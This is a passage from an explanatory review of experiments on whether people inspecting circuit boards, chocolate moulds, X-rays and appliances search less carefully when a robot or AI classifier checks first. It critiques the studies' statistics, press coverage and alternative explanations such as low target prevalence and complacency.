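Loafing is also hard to produce in a laboratory, where people know that someone is recording what they do. K. H. Price called a 1993 paper on the subject *Working Hard to Get People to Loaf*. The researchers tried to put participants at ease with a friendly experimenter, time to read the instructions and a chance to practise. They kept the experimenter out of sight during the task and tracked the mouse instead of the eyes because they considered this less obtrusive. They still suspect that laboratory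 experiments understate the effect, and recommend larger samples and studies in real workplaces.

In *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* (Brewer Gillham, 2023), a press article from the journal's publisher, Onnasch said that people tend to lose much more motivation in longer shifts when the work is routine and there is little monitoring or feedback. That is a reasonable expectation, but the experiment lasted 90 minutes, so it did not test longer shifts. Experienced inspectors might also do better than students, because they know which faults their machines tend to miss and may have to answer for a faulty part. In the same article, Cymek called for tests with skilled workers who routinely work in teams with robots.

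The researchers also chose a robot over a program on a screen because people tend to see something with a body as more of a social being. They reasoned that if machines can cause loafing at all, a robot should. They didn't include a group that saw the same marks from ordinary software, so the experiment cannot show whether the robot arm behind the partition made any difference. They suggest that future studies look at AI without a body.

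### How the press told it

The publisher's headline was a question about whether people get lazier when robots help them, and several outlets reported that they do. Gizmodo's *Humans Are More Likely to Slack Off When Working With Robots* makes this claim in its title, although its text reports that both groups spent about the same time on the task. Tech.co's *Study: Employees Become Lazier When Working with AI* misstates the result. It also calls the participants employees, though they were students, and mentions AI, though no AI inspected anything.

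The people who worked with the robot searched as much of each board as the solo group, took as long and believed they were trying hard, so "lazier" is a poor description of them. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, came closer with "Robotic helpers leave humans switched off". Its article still concludes that the robot's partners engaged in social loafing, but adds that both groups put in a reasonably similar amount of effort. Both statements can be true only if the lost effort was mental and the mouse recordings couldn't detect it, which is the researchers' hypothesis.

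Brewer Gillham correctly reports the equal search times and areas, but writes that people working with Panda caught fewer defects later in the task, once they had seen how many it flagged. This wording implies that they got worse over time. The experiment could not show that, because the robot missed nothing in the first three blocks, so there were no unmarked defects to test its partners on. They may have searched just as inattentively from the start.

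The magazine of SHRM, an American association for human-resources managers, presented the result as a sign that people have finally come to see robots as teammates. The researchers had assumed this but not measured it. SHRM also quotes an outside critic, Kathleen Richardson, who rejects the comparison with teamwork and thinks workers are just letting a tool do what they believe it can do. That would be complacency rather than loafing, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

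### Later studies

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the circuit-board experiment with a robot partner. The closest follow-up is Cymek's experiment in which marks were passed on. The partner was supposedly human, and second checkers showed no significant loafing. Other researchers have since studied people's effort alongside robots and artificial teammates, but in tasks other than inspection.

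In an experiment reported in *Behavioral Externalities of Process Automation*, two workers completed tasks one after the other for a joint project. Each earned a fixed payment plus a bonus that was larger the sooner the project was finished. Some participants worked with another person, and others worked with a robot that did either the first or the second task. Projects with a robot were finished more often and sooner, but the people in them took longer over their own tasks than people who worked with another person. The researchers had expected people to work faster with a robot because they would not have to worry about a co-worker dawdling.

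The difference came partly from participants who cared about other people's earnings, who tended to be more productive with a human co-worker than with a robot. Delaying a human partner reduces that person's earnings, but a robot has no earnings to lose. Inspectors might likewise make less effort alongside a machine if they feel no obligation towards it. But slow workers in this experiment held up the project, whereas a slow inspector may be searching more carefully, so working times don't measure the same thing in the two settings. The project benefited more when the robot went first, as it does on the circuit-board line.

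Ciminaghi, Allegretta and Balconi (2025), in *Cognitive Effort and User Experience in Real-Life Assembly Tasks*, compared people who assembled products alone, with another person, and with a collaborative robot. People reported a lighter workload with either partner, and the robot especially reduced the mental demand and effort they reported. This resembles the low effort ratings in the gift-bag experiment, but it is not evidence of loafing, because a partner who takes over part of the job should make it feel easier even to someone who is working as hard as before.

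*Perceived Teammate Identity and Cooperative Behavior in Hybrid Human–Artificial Agent Teams* (Getu, Ivanova-Stenzel and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which each team member was responsible for one segment of the work but could watch the others' segments and step in to help. Algorithms controlled all the teammates and behaved identically throughout, but some participants saw them openly labelled as artificial and others saw them with human-like cues. Participants put about a third less effort into helping when the teammates seemed human, both when participants received a fixed payment and when they competed against other teams.

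People did more for a partner they knew to be a machine, the opposite of what Onnasch and Panayotidis had expected. The finding may not apply to inspection. Participants in the online experiment could see when a teammate needed help, but a second checker has to search the board and find a crack to learn that the robot missed it.

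## How strong the circuit-board evidence is

The evidence that a robot partner made people less careful comes from five critical defects per person. *Lean back or lean in?* gives only the total number of participants, 42, but its averages fit 22 people working alone and 20 working with the robot. The people working alone therefore had 110 chances to find a critical defect and missed 17, while those working with the robot had 100 chances and missed 34. The gap is wide, but it comes from few people and few defects, and something other than the robot could have caused it.

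### Which side of the line the result falls on

The researchers compared the groups with a Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all 42 people by score and measures how far one group's ranks lie below the other's. The test suits scores that can only run from zero to five and bunch near the top. It gave U = 148.5. Dividing that by the 440 possible pairs of one person from each group gives 0.34, so a randomly chosen person who worked alone would have a better score than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 66% of the time, counting ties as half. If the groups did not differ, the figure would be 50%.

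The published test statistic, Z = −1.83, doesn't match the published p-value of .029. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the robot made no difference. For Z = −1.83, it is .034 in a one-sided test, which counts only gaps in the predicted direction, and .067 in a two-sided test, which counts gaps in either direction. The printed Z is probably an error, because the published effect size, r = .292, corresponds to Z = −1.89, which gives .029 in a one-sided test and .059 in a two-sided test. With either value of Z, the result passes the usual .05 threshold in a one-sided test and narrowly fails it in a two-sided test.

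*Lean back or lean in?* does not mention that the test was one-sided. The laboratory seems to use one-sided tests when it has predicted a direction, since Cymek later reported p = .035 for a Z of −1.81, which is also the one-sided value. The choice is defensible because the researchers had registered the prediction that the robot's partners would find fewer defects. But they expected this because they thought the partners would search less, and the partners did not measurably search less. The partners could also have found more defects, since the experimenters had told them to look for what the robot missed, and a one-sided test cannot detect a difference in that direction.

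Welch's t-test, which compares averages and allows one group to vary more than the other, gives a different result, with t = 2.29 and a two-sided p of about .03. It gives more weight to the few partners who missed nearly everything, whereas a ranking uses only the fact that they came last. Neither test is clearly the right one, and because the result depends on which is used, the evidence is suggestive at best.

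The researchers excluded the woman who found none of the defects the robot had missed, because they concluded that she had misunderstood the task. This worked against their own hypothesis, since including her would have lowered the partners' average from 3.30 to 3.14. She may have misunderstood, but she could also be an extreme case of the behaviour under study, because she re-marked every defect the robot had marked and found nothing else.

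### How large the difference could be

People working alone found, on average, 0.93 more of the five critical defects than people working with the robot. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from 0.10 to 1.76. The true difference could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to more than a third of the critical defects.

Cohen's d, which divides the difference by the typical spread between people so that it can be compared with other studies, is 0.73, with an interval from 0.10 to 1.35. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A two-sided test on 42 people has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 0.9 or larger, which here means finding roughly 1.15 fewer defects out of five. If the true effect were half the observed size, a study this size would detect it only about one time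 in five, and detecting it reliably would take about 240 people.

The researchers planned for large effects, but their calculation was for measures such as search time, which they recorded in every block. They could measure critical defects only once. In a study this small, the gap usually reaches significance only in samples where it is unusually wide, so the published gap is more likely to overstate the true one than to understate it.

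The finding that both groups searched equally hard is just as uncertain. Converted to the same scale, the difference between the groups was about 0.3 for the area uncovered and 0.1 for search time. The intervals reach about 0.9 and 0.7, so a moderate loss of effort remains possible. This matters little for area, because both groups uncovered nearly all of each board, but a modest difference in search time is harder to dismiss. The researchers also left the last block out of both tests, although it was the only block in which careless searching could make the robot's partners miss a defect.

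All participants had the same five critical defects to find. If one or two happened to be of a kind that people overlook after seeing many marked examples, the result would be weak evidence about other defects. A larger study could give each participant a different set of defects.

### Who was in which group

Participants signed up for one of two separately advertised studies, and the article does not describe random assignment. Cymek, however, randomly assigned participants in the mammogram experiment with marks withheld. People who choose a study with a robot may be more curious about technology, more trusting of it or less interested in searching pictures for an hour and a half. Nobody knows whether the groups differed in these ways or in which direction that would have changed the result.

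The experiment also couldn't show whether the two groups were equally good at finding defects to begin with. Because the robot marked every defect in the first three blocks, its partners had nothing to find by themselves until the last block. Before starting, everyone had to find one defect of each type on a printed sheet, but this only showed that they knew what to look for. A short block without marks, before anyone heard about a robot partner, would have tested whether the groups differed in skill.

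All the participants were students with a background in human factors, which covers how people come to rely too much on machines. They may have been more alert to this danger than other people, in which case the experiment understates the effect. They may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for. No group worked with a human partner, so the experiment cannot show whether a robot makes people more or less careful than a colleague would.

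### Rare defects

Even if the two groups were equally skilled and the difference is real, it could have nothing to do with robots, because people working alone had far more defects to find. They came across 24 defects in every block, and about one image in four contained at least one. The robot's partners inspected 240 images without coming across an unmarked defect, and over the whole session fewer than two images in a hundred contained one.

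The low-prevalence effect can be large even when people work alone. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) reports that in a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. On the circuit boards, people working alone missed 15% of the critical defects and those working with the robot missed 34%. The tasks are too different to compare closely, but rarity alone can evidently produce a gap of this size.

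*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the effect in radiologists and airport screeners, not only in novices, and calls it stubborn. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also raised the number of false alarms.

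Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on how the rarity of targets affects people's searches. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, and this criterion became stricter by 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity, or how well they could tell a target from a harmless spot, did not reliably change. The largest shifts in criterion came from small studies, so the average may be somewhat too high.

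If this account is right and the robot's partners had become reluctant to mark anything on the circuit boards, they should also have raised fewer false alarms than people working alone. Cymek's second checkers, who saw a partner's marks, raised significantly fewer false alarms than the first checkers, and their average was also below that of people working alone. *Lean back or lean in?* does not report how many false alarms people raised, but its data are public, and counting the wrong marks, if the files include them, would be an easy test.

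Other evidence weakens the case for rarity. Caruso and colleagues found a much larger shift in experiments that told people after every image whether they had been right, and some recent experiments found no shift without feedback. The circuit-board experiment gave none. The robot's partners also saw 72 marked defects in the first three blocks, and no one has established whether seeing a defect that someone else has marked counts as encountering one. The second checkers in Cymek's experiment also went through 240 images without an unmarked target, and then found nearly as many targets as people working alone did, though the sudden end of their partner's marks may have alerted them.

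A recent experiment suggests that people may miss rare targets because their minds wander more when targets are rare. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. For some people, a tenth of the displays contained a T, and for others half did. A quarter of the displays were followed by a question about whether the person had been thinking about the search or about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. On displays that contained a target, those who searched for rare targets reported more mind wandering. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, the rarity of the targets added little to their predictions.

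Dewis and colleagues leave open the possibility that rarity has an effect of its own, because several of their statistical models fitted the data almost equally well. Their results are also hard to explain by a change of criterion alone. People whose minds wandered made more false alarms as well as more misses, whereas people who had only become more reluctant to report a target should make fewer false alarms. If the robot's partners turned out to make false alarms as often as people working alone, inattention would be the better explanation.

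### Marks that draw the eye

A red mark draws attention to one spot, and possibly away from the rest of the board. This probably mattered because participants saw four boards at a time. Each block had 20 screens, and the robot placed 24 marks in each of the first three blocks and 19 in the last, or about one per screen. A critical defect will often have appeared on the same screen as a mark on another board, or even on the same board.

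Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, tested whether such marks impair search. They randomly assigned 163 people to three groups, all of whom searched for a T among Ls on a background that resembled breast tissue. One group saw no marks. The other two saw a red circle around one letter in every display that contained a T. The circle surrounded the T in 75% of these displays for one group and 25% for the other. Nobody told the participants how accurate the circles were.

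When a mostly reliable circle surrounded the wrong letter, people found only 42% of the targets, compared with 62% when the misplaced circle was an unreliable one and 63% for people who saw no circles. A circle attracts attention equally well whether or not it is usually right, so the harm must have come from what people had learned about the circles. Overall, the mostly reliable circles still raised the share of targets found from 63% to 78%.

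The same pattern would explain the circuit-board results if the partners learned that the robot's marks were good and then stopped searching soon after looking at the marked spot. The equal search times seem to contradict this, but the researchers published only the average time for all the boards in a block, so people could have spent less time on screens with a mark and more on screens without one. The mouse recordings would show whether they did, and whether the critical defects they missed were mostly on screens with a mark.

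In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) showed people unmarked mammograms with a written message beside them, such as "Cancer Present". People still relied on the computer too much when it was wrong.

### Complacency and looking without noticing

The researchers' explanation is that people working with the robot kept uncovering the boards but stopped paying full attention to them. The best support comes from *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), which tested this explanation with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, a computer aid proposed a diagnosis. Participants could verify it by clicking on tanks and flow meters to see their readings for ten seconds. As with the circuit boards, people had to uncover the information, so the computer recorded which readings they had uncovered.

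In the first experiment, with 56 engineering students, the aid gave correct diagnoses for three blocks and then a wrong one. Eighteen students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Seven of them had not opened all the readings they needed, which is complacency in the ordinary sense. The other 11 accepted it even though they had opened every reading and the readings contradicted it. Students who noticed the error spent longer than usual on the contradictory readings, but those who missed it spent no more time on them than on the others.

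The second experiment, with 88 students, tested what such people had taken in. The simulation stopped as soon as a participant accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and the experimenters asked what the readings had been. Of the 11 people who accepted it, six had checked too little and five had checked everything, but four of those five could not correctly say what they had seen. Three of the four reported a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when the flow was much lower. Only four of the 77 people who caught the error had gaps of this kind.

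These are small numbers, and the three who remembered a normal flow may have reconstructed it from the diagnosis. Still, this is direct evidence that people can open the right information and fail to register it, which the circuit-board researchers could only infer. It also happened without a teammate, since the aid was software that nobody described as a partner or scored jointly with the participant. If the robot's partners behaved in the same way, their lapse was complacency, and calling it social loafing adds nothing to the explanation.

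Manzey and colleagues also varied people's earlier experience with the aid. About 20% of those who had never seen it fail accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5% of those who had seen one failure at the beginning. The length of the reliable period made no significant difference: six people accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and five did after twenty. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that vigilance declines steadily with each correct mark. Onnasch and Wickens (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, instead attribute overreliance to the long period without failure. The results from Manzey and colleagues imply that a single visible mistake by the robot in the first block of circuit boards might have removed much of the effect.

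*Lean back or lean in?* cites a study of airline pilots that provides weaker support. Twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a one-hour flight in a full simulator while a device tracked their eyes. They often failed to check the autopilot's mode or to notice that it had changed, and at other times they looked at the display without working out what the mode meant for the aircraft. Some of these lapses came from gaps in their understanding of a complicated system rather than from inattention, and spotting a crack in a circuit board requires no such understanding. The study also had no group of pilots who flew without automation, so it cannot show that the autopilot caused the lapses.

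### Conditions that would separate the explanations

The two groups in the circuit-board experiment differed in several ways at once. Three further groups would separate most of them:

| Group | Unmarked defects are rare | Sees marks | Believes a robot went first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo condition (2023) | No | No | No |
| Robot partner (2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New: alone, with few defects | Yes | No | No |
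| New: same marks, from ordinary software | Yes | Yes | No |
| New: robot partner, marks withheld | No | No | Yes |

The most useful addition would be a group that works alone and sees few defects. They would inspect 240 boards without a defect, then the same five critical defects. If they missed about 1.7 of the five, as the robot's partners did, rarity would be enough to explain the result. If they missed about 0.8, as people in the solo condition did, the marks or the partner would have to be the cause.

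The group given marks from ordinary software would show whether it matters that a robot made the marks. If that group missed as many defects as the robot group, teamwork would not be needed to explain the misses. The group with marks withheld would show whether believing they have a capable partner is enough to make people careless while they are still finding many defects themselves. Cymek's participants did not become careless in that situation, although they thought their partner was human.

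The marks' pull on attention is harder to separate from trust in the robot, because people learn from the marks that the robot is good. Moher and colleagues separated the two by making the marks less accurate. A circuit-board version could have the robot mark harmless spots as often as defects, but it would then also test how people cope with false alarms. Each of these groups would need considerably more than 20 people.

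### What the lost attention costs

Even if the effect is exactly as large as the published averages, the robot and the person together do better than either alone. The robot appeared to find 91 of the 96 defects in the session, and the person could add some of the remaining five. People working alone found an average of 19.27 of the 24 defects in a block, or about 77 over the four blocks. (The article prints "out of 96", but it also gives the rate as 80%, which fits only 24.)

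| Who inspects | Defects found, of 96 | Defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 77.1 | 18.9 |
| Robot alone | 91 | 5 |
| Robot, then a person who searches like the robot's partners | 94.3 | 1.7 |
| Robot, then a person who searches like the solo condition | 95.2 | 0.8 |

Out of every 96 defects, the lost attention lets about one more through, but the pair still finds 17 that a person alone would miss. At the experiment's defect rate, 10,000 boards would contain 3,000 defects. A person alone would miss about 590 of them, and the robot alone about 156. The robot and a second checker would together miss 24 if the checker were as attentive as people working alone, and 53 if the checker were as attentive as the robot's partners. The difference is 29 defects, with a confidence interval of 3 to 55. These extra misses would be unacceptable in pacemakers, though probably tolerable in toys.

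The calculation assumes that people leave the robot's correct marks in place, but participants could delete any mark with a right click. The robot's partners added 3.3 defects on average, so wrongly deleting one correct mark in 28 would have cancelled their contribution. This possibility is worth taking seriously because people working with an automated aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone in the experiments of a separate paper on time pressure, also titled *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*. People inspecting the circuit boards were not in a hurry and may have deleted far fewer correct marks, but the published results do not include the number.

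## Factory inspection with an AI classifier

The participants in the circuit-board experiment believed that a robot had inspected the boards before them. Many factories instead use an *AI classifier*, software that sorts images of products into good and faulty ones. A worker sees its verdict and then decides whether to pass or reject the product. The main experiments with classifiers were designed to compare ways of presenting the verdict, not to measure whether people become less careful. But the classifiers are sometimes wrong, so the results also show how often people catch the errors.

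### Chocolate bars with a box in the wrong place

Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, simulated inspection in a chocolate factory. They ran two experiments, each with 30 people from a university participant pool in Dresden. Each image showed a mould of 81 chocolate bars, and participants had five seconds to decide whether one of the bars was faulty. Before each image, they saw the AI's verdict on the mould, either "faulty" or "okay". In half of the session, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the verdict was "faulty".

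The researchers simulated the AI, writing its verdicts and placing its boxes themselves so that they could control how often each kind of error occurred. In 10% of the images it missed a fault, in another 10% it reported a fault in an intact mould, and in a further 10% its verdict was correct but the box surrounded an intact bar while the real fault was elsewhere. Real systems can make this last error because a separate algorithm usually produces the highlights, and it can misrepresent what the classifier responded to. The verdict was right for 80% of the moulds, and both the verdict and the box were right for 70%. Two thirds of the moulds were faulty.

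One experiment used six kinds of fault, from air bubbles, which people rarely missed, to fractures, which they missed almost half the time. The other used only fractures, on an evenly lit image, and showed 150 moulds in each half of the session instead of 90. These are the shares of moulds that participants judged wrongly:

| What the AI did | Six fault types, verdict only | Six fault types, verdict and box | Fractures, verdict only | Fractures, verdict and box |
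|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the fault, box in the right place | 19.3% | 5.0% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Found the fault, box in the wrong place | 17.2% | 27.4% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Missed the fault | 23.3% | 25.9% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Reported a fault in an intact mould | 7.9% | 8.1% | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| Passed an intact mould | 1.9% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| All moulds | 14.3% | 8.7% | 24.3% | 12.5% |

(In the verdict-only half, participants saw no boxes, so the first two rows describe the same situation there.)

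Boxes helped a great deal overall, halving the errors with fractures, and did harm only when misplaced. With fractures, a correct box prevented about 31 errors per 100 moulds and a misplaced one caused about 25. If people kept behaving the same way, the boxes would therefore do more good than harm until more than half of them were misplaced.

When the AI correctly called a mould faulty but put the box around an intact bar, people often concluded that the AI was wrong and the whole mould was fine. Blind trust doesn't explain these errors, since anyone who simply accepted the verdict would have been right every time. Müller and colleagues compare this to an AI that labels a photograph "dog" but highlights the grass, where nobody would conclude that the picture contained no dog. They suggest that participants may not have known that a correct verdict can come with a wrong highlight. Or participants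 may have been saving effort, since checking one box takes a moment and checking 81 bars takes most of the five seconds.

### Where people looked

The researchers also tracked participants' eyes, so this study, unlike most studies of second checkers, directly recorded how people searched. When the box was misplaced, people spent less time on the rest of the mould than when they saw the verdict alone, 0.7 seconds instead of 1.2 with the six fault types and 1.6 instead of 2.6 with fractures. They also looked at the real fault less often, in 75.5% of moulds instead of 85.8% with the six fault types and in 53.6% instead of 74.9% with fractures.

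The time per mould didn't fall, because people spent the time they saved on the empty box. Recording only how long people took would not have revealed the narrower search. The robot's marks on the circuit boards may have shifted attention in the same way.

With fractures, the share of moulds in which people looked at the fault fell by 21 percentage points and errors rose by 25, so not looking probably accounts for most of the extra errors. When the AI missed a fracture, people probably made many of their errors by looking at it without noticing it. Their eyes landed on or right beside the fracture in about 68% of those moulds, whether or not the system could draw boxes. Yet they passed 43% of the moulds in the half where the system gave only a verdict and 51% in the half where it could also draw boxes. Even if they passed every mould in which they never looked at the fracture, they must also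 have passed at least 12% of all these moulds in the first half and 19% in the second after looking at it. The fractures were hard to see, though, so someone working without AI could also look at one and miss it.

Participants differed a lot in how long they searched after a misplaced box, but no separate group had stopped searching. A few searched very briefly, a few searched extensively, and the rest fell in between. Müller and colleagues also mention another of their studies, with several faults in one mould, in which a few participants stopped looking for more once the AI had highlighted one.

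### Why missed faults did little extra harm

When the AI missed a fault, it drew no box on the screen. The researchers expected that people used to seeing boxes might take this as reassurance and make more errors. Errors rose slightly in both experiments, but not significantly, and people looked at the missed faults as often as before. The researchers concluded that overreliance was not a problem in their study. The only hint of it was that people accepted a correct "okay" verdict 0.2 to 0.3 seconds faster when the system could draw boxes.

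The AI's low reliability may explain this. Of the moulds it passed, 30% were faulty, so attentive participants had good reason to check them. By contrast, the robot in the circuit-board experiment missed nothing for three quarters of the session. Müller and colleagues consider this explanation, citing earlier findings that people rely less on cues that are often wrong, but they prefer the explanation that faults in chocolate bars are less ambiguous than those on X-rays. The lack of a mark on an X-ray can persuade someone that an ambiguous shadow is harmless, whereas any deviation in a chocolate bar is a fault because all the bars should look the same. Both explanations could be true, and separating them would take an experiment that showed the same moulds with a more reliable AI.

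Faults were also so common that the low-prevalence effect could not appear. The researchers acknowledge that people might search differently if faults were as rare as they are in most factories. They add that a high fault rate can be realistic when people review only the images the AI is uncertain about.

The conclusion that people didn't rely too much on the AI applies only to the boxes. Everyone saw a verdict in both halves of the session, and the verdict alone seems to have influenced people. In the verdict-only half of the fractures experiment, participants missed 43% of the fractures when the AI had passed the mould and about 32% when it had reported the fault. Either a wrong "okay" made people search less, or a correct "faulty" made them search more. We would need to know how many fractures they would have missed without a verdict to tell which.

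### Siemens workers and a quality score

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested a real classifier with people who inspect products for a living. In the summer of 2021, 56 workers at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, took part during their working hours. The analysis includes 48 of them, who had worked there for almost 14 years on average. Each inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which had missing, wrong or faulty components. They had 35 minutes and could compare each board with a picture of a faultless one.

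The classifier was trained only on images of 200 faultless boards. It gave each new image a quality score from 0 to 100 based on how closely it resembled them. The researchers told workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how accurate it was. They randomly assigned workers to see either the score alone or the score with a *heatmap*, a coloured overlay that showed where the board differed most from the faultless ones.

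Workers who saw heatmaps found 93.0% of the defects, compared with 82.0% for workers who saw only the AI's score. Heatmaps also raised the average of two rates, the share of defective boards rejected and the share of good boards passed, from 88.6% to 96.3%. The published version of the paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 12.0 percentage points for this gain. Workers in both groups took about five seconds per board.

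The AI alone found 92.9% of the defects. Workers with the bare score did considerably worse than this, although they were supposed to correct the AI's mistakes, and workers with heatmaps did about as well as the AI. Workers with the bare score each missed about five of the 28 defects, while the AI missed only two, so at least three of the five were defects that the AI had flagged and the worker passed anyway. Most of their misses therefore came from rejecting correct warnings rather than from trusting the AI too much. Researchers call this reluctance to accept a machine's verdict *algorithm aversion*, the opposite of complacency. Heatmaps may have reduced it by letting workers see what the score referred to.

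Heatmaps also raised the share of wrong verdicts that workers overruled, from 86.4% to 96.9%. This result rests on few images, because the AI was wrong about only five of the 200 boards, missing two defects and flagging three good boards. The 22 workers who saw only the score met 110 wrong verdicts and accepted 15, while the 26 with heatmaps met 130 and accepted four. The paper doesn't report how many of the accepted verdicts were missed defects and how many were false alarms. Even if all four that the heatmap group accepted were missed defects, those workers caught the defects the AI had missed in at least 48 of 52 chances (26 workers with two defects each).

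These workers were therefore good at finding defects the AI missed, but less good at accepting its correct warnings. If the factory had rejected every board the AI flagged and had the heatmap group search only the others, the workers and the AI would have caught more than 99% of the defects, assuming the workers searched as well as before. They would also have scrapped the three good boards. Two defects are too few to generalise from, since they may simply have been easy for a person to see.

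Participants also had little time to become complacent. Wrong verdicts came at random points in the session, not after a long run of correct ones. In addition, 14% of the Siemens boards were defective, which the researchers say is more than inspectors normally see.

The exclusions matter more than the paper's summary suggests. Six workers ran out of time, five of whom saw only the score, without a heatmap, so the finding that the two groups were equally fast covers only workers who finished. As preregistered, the researchers also excluded one worker with a heatmap whose result was far below the rest of the group. With this worker included, the gain in defects found falls from 11.0 to 8.6 percentage points and is no longer significant, though the gain in the combined measure still is. Siemens funded one of the researchers, who declares no competing interest.

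### Radiologists with the same kind of help

In early 2024, Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 113 radiologists in the United States, who each examined 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lung lesion. A different classifier scored the images in the same way, and 52 of the radiologists also saw a heatmap. The researchers had also run the circuit-board task in 2021 with people recruited on the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, including some who worked without any AI. The results of all three experiments are:

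| | Siemens workers | Radiologists | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 48 | 113 | 430 |
| **Defects or lesions found** | | | |
| Without AI | not tested | not tested | 53.6% |
| With the score | 82.0% | 90.4% | 66.4% |
| With score and heatmap | 93.0% | 90.4% | 77.7% |
| By the AI alone | 92.9% | 71.4% | 92.9% |
| **Wrong verdicts overruled** | | | |
| With the score | 86.4% | 57.7% | 65.8% |
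| With score and heatmap | 96.9% | 50.8% | 79.1% |
| **Correct verdicts followed** | | | |
| With the score | 93.5% | 72.4% | 92.9% |
| With score and heatmap | 98.6% | 82.1% | 95.2% |

Heatmaps made radiologists more willing to accept the AI's correct verdicts, which improved their combined measure from 79.1% to 83.8%. The heatmaps didn't help radiologists find more lesions or overrule more of the AI's errors. If anything, radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer errors, but the difference was about a third of an image per person, and the paper reports no test of it.

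Most of the wrong verdicts that radiologists accepted were probably false alarms. The AI again erred on five images, missing two lesions and flagging three healthy chests. Radiologists in both groups found 90.4% of the seven lesions, or 6.3 on average. The AI had flagged five, so they must have found at least 1.3 of the two it missed. That means a radiologist with a heatmap overruled at most 1.2 of the three false alarms on average. Radiologists had reason to be cautious, since overlooking a lesion is worse than ordering a scan for a healthy patient. The coloured patch may also have made a harmless shadow look more suspicious.

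The experiments on circuit boards and X-rays differ in how easily a person can check the highlighted spot. An inspector can compare a circuit board with a picture of a faultless one, and if the highlighted component is present and the right way round, the alarm is false. This may be why heatmaps also helped the online participants, who had no experience with circuit boards. Healthy chests differ from one patient to another, so a radiologist has no such picture and must judge the shadow itself. *You can only verify when you know the answer*, an online experiment with 200 people, supports this reading. Explanations showing which parts of the input the AI had used made people rely less on its wrong verdicts when the decision was easy. The benefit disappeared as decisions became harder, and for the hardest ones the explanations may have made people rely on the AI more.

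People also do better when they know more about what they are inspecting. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), participants looked for visual defects in video games with the help of an AI that described and judged the images. The AI's help made them more accurate, but its wrong descriptions or verdicts made them significantly less accurate. Participants who also received detailed background knowledge corrected more of the AI's errors.

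Highlighted images do not usually help as much as they did at Siemens. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a systematic review of 68 studies in which people saw such highlights, found that the highlights sometimes helped but quite often made no difference or did harm. Benefits were less common when people had to judge the image than when they had to judge the AI.

### Why these experiments don't measure lost effort

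Everyone in the Siemens experiment saw the AI's score, so the results don't show whether the score itself made people search less. Workers who saw only the score found 82% of the defects, and those who also saw the heatmap found 11 percentage points more, but we don't know how many they would have found without the score. The experiment with radiologists has the same limitation. Neither experiment recorded where people looked, so time per image is the only sign of effort.

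The researchers had registered a comparison with people working without AI, but only the online experiment includes one. In it, people with no AI found 53.6% of the defects, compared with 66.4% for those with the score and 77.7% for those with the heatmap as well. The AI therefore helped, but these figures don't show whether people searched as hard as they would have without it. The AI had flagged 26 of the 28 defects, so the large gain on those could outweigh a drop on the two it missed, which the paper doesn't report separately. Half of the 861 people who started the online experiment dropped out, failed the tutorial, ran out of time or were excluded for other reasons, so those who remained were probably more diligent than average.

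In Müller and colleagues' experiment with six fault types, the same 30 people also inspected three blocks of 30 moulds without any AI verdict, before, between and after the blocks with AI. Their overall error rate without AI was no different from their error rate with the verdict alone, and higher than with the boxes. But the verdict could have helped people on the moulds the AI judged correctly and hurt them on the ones it got wrong, leaving the overall rate unchanged. The article doesn't report the unaided blocks in detail because the researchers collected that data for a student project on another question. They suspected that searching alone between the AI blocks might make people more self-reliant, so they left unaided blocks out of the fractures experiment.

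The data from both chocolate experiments are public. If they include eye movements from the unaided blocks, someone could compare how people searched faulty moulds when they had no AI verdict with how they searched those the AI had wrongly passed. This would directly measure lost effort, although in each AI block, each person saw only nine faults that the AI had missed.

### A factory that wants people to look less

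*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at a kitchen-appliance factory in Turkey that put an AI classifier and two robot arms on its assembly line. One arm moves a camera over the glass and metal surfaces of a cooker hood while software looks for defects, marks any it finds on a screen, and sounds an alert. The other arm tests whether the hood works. The operator checks the marked spots and makes the final decision.

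The time to check a hood fell from 82 to 61 seconds, and one operator now does a job that used to take three. Operators wearing or facing eye trackers looked at the hood 82% less often than before and reported a significantly lower mental load. In interviews, several said they felt less directly engaged when the robots took over part of the task, and some were wary of leaving quality decisions to the AI.

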